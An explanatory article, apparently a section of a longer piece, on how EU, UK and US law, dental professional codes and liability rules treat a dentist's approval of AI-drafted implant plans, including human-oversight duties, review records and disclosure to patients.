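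Some planners may be exempt from the new requirements for longer. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a planner before that date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. The exemption covers "operators", which includes clinics as well as makers, so a practice using an exempt planner wouldn't have the oversight duty either. Makers update planning software often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, which may affect public hospitals.

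The Omnibus also requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where makers can skip requirements because device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission may limit Article 14, among other requirements, but not Article 26. A clinic could therefore still have to assign a trained person to oversee an AI planner, even if the planner's maker follows only the device rules on oversight.

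Medical devices may be exempted from this part of the Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a separate Commission proposal under which the high-risk requirements would apply to devices only if the Commission specifically said so. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing the overlap between the Act and the medical device rules. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, the committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, though some of its members are paid to assess devices and would benefit from more testing.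 None of this is law yet, and the Council of the European Union (2026) reports that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

In late 2026, the AI literacy requirement is probably the part of the Act that most affects an EU dental practice. The practice must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but under the Omnibus it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level.

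### Does a quick click count as a human decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision to drill into a patient's jaw would presumably have such effects. It is less clear whether the decision is still solely automated if a dentist has approved the plan.

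van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, examines how the article might apply to medicine. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, interprets it as requiring meaningful involvement by someone who has the competence and authority to change the decision. A dentist who compares the plan with the scans and is free to reject it should meet that test. An approval after two seconds probably wouldn't, because any company could then avoid the law by adding a button. But no court seems to have decided this for a treatment plan.

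The nearest ruling is the SCHUFA case of December 2023, which was about loans. The EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in itself, although a bank made the final choice, because the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was low. By analogy, an AI's proposed treatment plan might count as the decision if the dentists at a clinic almost always approve its plans. However, a high approval rate doesn't show how carefully the dentists reviewed the plans, so a court would need other evidence. Whether a proposal counts as the decision will probably depend on the individual case, as van Kolfschooten expects.

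If Article 22 applied, then because the plan uses health data, the clinic would generally need either the patient's explicit consent to the automated decision or a law that allows it in the public interest. The usual consent form for surgery probably wouldn't cover this. If the clinic relied on consent, the patient could also demand human intervention and contest the plan. It would be much simpler for a clinician to review the plan properly before approving it.

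The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, treating a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

### Which software does the FDA regulate?

US federal law mainly regulates the software, not the clinician's approval of its output. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from January 2026, explains which programs for clinicians fall outside device regulation. Congress set four conditions, and a program has to meet all of them:

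1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads a patient's drug list, suggests delaying an extraction and cites the guideline it used might meet all four conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the first condition, which an implant planner fails because it analyses a CBCT scan. The planner is therefore a device, however clearly it explains its plan. The fourth condition concerns only what the software makes possible, so a program can meet it by showing its sources even if no clinician reads them.

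The January guidance replaced a version from 2022. Under the old version, software that gave one specific recommendation was generally a device. The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but Covington (2026), in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, doesn't regard it as a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency didn't ask for public comment first and that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. The revision changes little for implant planning because the condition about images is in the statute.

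### Do any US states regulate the approval itself?

Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows health practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or a course of treatment from a patient's records. They must act within their licence, review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and tell patients that they use AI. "Course of treatment" seems to cover an implant plan, although the reference to the Medical Board is awkward for dentists because a different board licenses them. The law doesn't specify how thorough the review has to be.

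Illinois's 2025 law on AI in therapy forbids licensed professionals to let AI generate treatment plans unless they review and approve the plans. That law covers only mental health, and no state seems to have an equivalent rule for dental or surgical plans. Utah's pilot with Doctronic covers only prescription renewals.

### What do the dental bodies expect?

Under the American Dental Association's code of conduct, dentists should explain the proposed treatment and reasonable alternatives so that patients can take part in the decision. The code also classes recommending unnecessary treatment as unethical, so a dentist who drills a healthy tooth because software marked it would have difficulty shifting responsibility to the software.

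In the UK, the General Dental Council's *Standards for the Dental Team* require valid consent and complete, accurate records made at the time. Dentists must also put patients' interests before those of any business and work within their own competence. Competence may be the most important requirement for AI planning, because a dentist who couldn't plan an implant unaided may not be able to judge the software's plan and probably shouldn't approve it. These general duties apply whether the dentist, a technician or software drafted the plan.

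### Who is liable if an approved plan injures the patient?

In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) discuss how liability may fall on the surgeon, the hospital and the developer. They note that there is little formal precedent, so the grounds in the table are partly predictions about how courts would reason. The examples apply those grounds to the missing molar.

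| Who | Possible ground | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or dentist | Following advice that a reasonably careful colleague would have recognised as wrong | The dentist never opened the slices, which clearly show the canal above its outline |
| Hospital or practice | Choosing unsuitable software, or failing to maintain and monitor it | The practice didn't install an update that corrected the outlines |
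| Developer | Defective design, poor testing or failure to warn | The company knew its outlines were unreliable on one make of scanner and didn't tell users |

The clinician, the hospital and the developer could all be at fault for the same injury, but the clinician seems the least likely to avoid liability. Courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool, and Hashimoto and colleagues report that doctors have been held liable for relying on wrong guidelines or diagnostic software. A developer can also use its contract with the hospital to disclaim liability or make the hospital cover its losses.

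The white paper cites a survey of the public in which clinicians who rejected an AI's advice to depart from standard care were no safer from blame when the patient was harmed. The respondents were not a real jury, but the result suggests that a dentist can't avoid liability simply by always rejecting unusual plans.

A new EU product liability directive should make claims against developers easier. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to show that the planner was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless.

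### Blame without the time to check?

One criticism of these rules is that they make the approver the person to blame without securing the time, information and authority to refuse.

This argument is most convincing when applied to review time, because none of the rules above sets a minimum. Article 26 leaves clinics free to organise their own resources, although a court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time. Suppose a dental chain gives an employed dentist 30 minutes a day to approve 20 plans. That allows 90 seconds per plan, and a five-minute review of each would take 100 minutes. If a faulty plan gets through, the record contains the dentist's name but not that of the manager who set the schedule.

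The criticism about information is partly right. Article 14 of the EU AI Act would require makers to help, but not before 2028. US dentists can read the test results that the FDA publishes when it clears a product, but these results, like those for Dentsply Sirona's tool, may not show whether dentists notice the software's mistakes.

A dentist can refuse to carry out any plan they consider unsafe, and the AI Act would require clinics to give overseers the authority to do so. But an employee whose manager counts approvals may find it hard to refuse.

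The reply is that patients need a named person who is responsible. That person has a reason to look for mistakes and the power to stop the treatment, and an injured patient knows whom to ask for an explanation. Without such a person, the company could blame the clinic and the clinic could blame the software. This concern is older than modern AI. According to van Kolfschooten, the law that preceded Article 22 was partly meant to stop human decision-makers from shifting their responsibility to machines.

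The reply justifies naming someone, but not holding that person solely responsible. Reviewers miss many errors even when checking plans is their regular job, and none of the experiments tested whether the threat of liability makes them catch more. It would be fairer to hold the dentist responsible for the decision and the practice responsible for the conditions under which the dentist reviews plans. For example, the practice could be required to record how much time it schedules for reviews and to let dentists send plans back without losing pay.

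Hashimoto and colleagues recommend that hospitals have a committee to vet AI systems, regular audits of their performance, and specific training and credentials for the surgeons who use them. A small dental practice can't do all this alone, and the white paper suggests that practices work with specialty societies and insurers.

### What should an approval record contain?

If a record contains only the approver's name and the time of approval, it is enough to establish who is to blame but not what went wrong. None of these rules seems to prescribe a record for approving an AI-drafted implant or aligner plan, so the entries below are a suggestion.

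| Entry | Who or what fills it in | What it can show later |
|---|---|---|
| Software version, settings and scan dates | Software | Whether an old scan or a changed limit caused the fault |
| Original plan and approved plan | Software | What the clinician changed |
| Reason for each change | Clinician | Whether it was a correction or a preference |
| The clinician's own key measurements | Clinician | Whether the clinician looked at the images |
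| Warnings and how they were resolved | Software and clinician | Whether the clinician ignored a flagged problem |
| Options discussed and the patient's choice | Clinician | Whether the plan fits the patient's wishes |
| Approver, time of approval and review time | Software | Who decided, and how quickly |
| Treatment actually given | Clinician | Whether the clinician departed from the plan |

Software can fill in much of this, so the dentist might need to type only a few lines. A measurement entered by the dentist is better evidence of a review than the time spent on it, but only if the dentist can't copy it from the software's summary. The software should therefore hide its own figure until the dentist has entered one.

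Dentists may resist keeping a detailed record because a patient's lawyer could use it against them. Some would probably fill it with standard phrases. But the record protects careful dentists, who can use it to show that they measured the bone and that the canal was hard to see on the scan. It could also show that the practice allowed only 90 seconds for the review.

The AI Act will require clinics to keep any logs they control from a high-risk system, generally for at least six months. Six months is too short for implants, which can fail years after placement, so a clinic should keep the approval record for as long as the rest of the patient's file.

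### What should dentists tell patients?

Texas requires practitioners to disclose this use of AI. Van Kolfschooten finds it unclear whether clinicians in the EU must disclose every use of AI, and notes that the AI Act's right to an explanation excludes decisions made with medical devices.

Hashimoto and colleagues recommend that the surgeon tell the patient what the AI does, what risks it adds, how the surgeon can overrule it and how care might differ without it. They say the surgeon should also disclose their own training and experience with the system. They warn that some patients expect AI to make an operation error-free, while others are deeply afraid of its errors.

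For the missing molar, the dentist could briefly explain that software suggested the implant's size and position, that they checked the suggestion against the scan, and what they changed. If planning by hand is an option, the dentist should mention it. If the patient asks whether the software makes the implant more likely to last, the dentist can say that nobody has shown that it does.

A dentist should tell a patient "I've checked the plan" only after reviewing it in full, because the patient will reasonably assume that the dentist did more than read the summary.

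A patient may know something the planner doesn't, such as a new medicine or a preference for a bridge. The dentist should therefore tell patients about the software before approving the plan, while it is still easy to change. This conversation won't catch a misplaced nerve outline, since few patients could recognise one.
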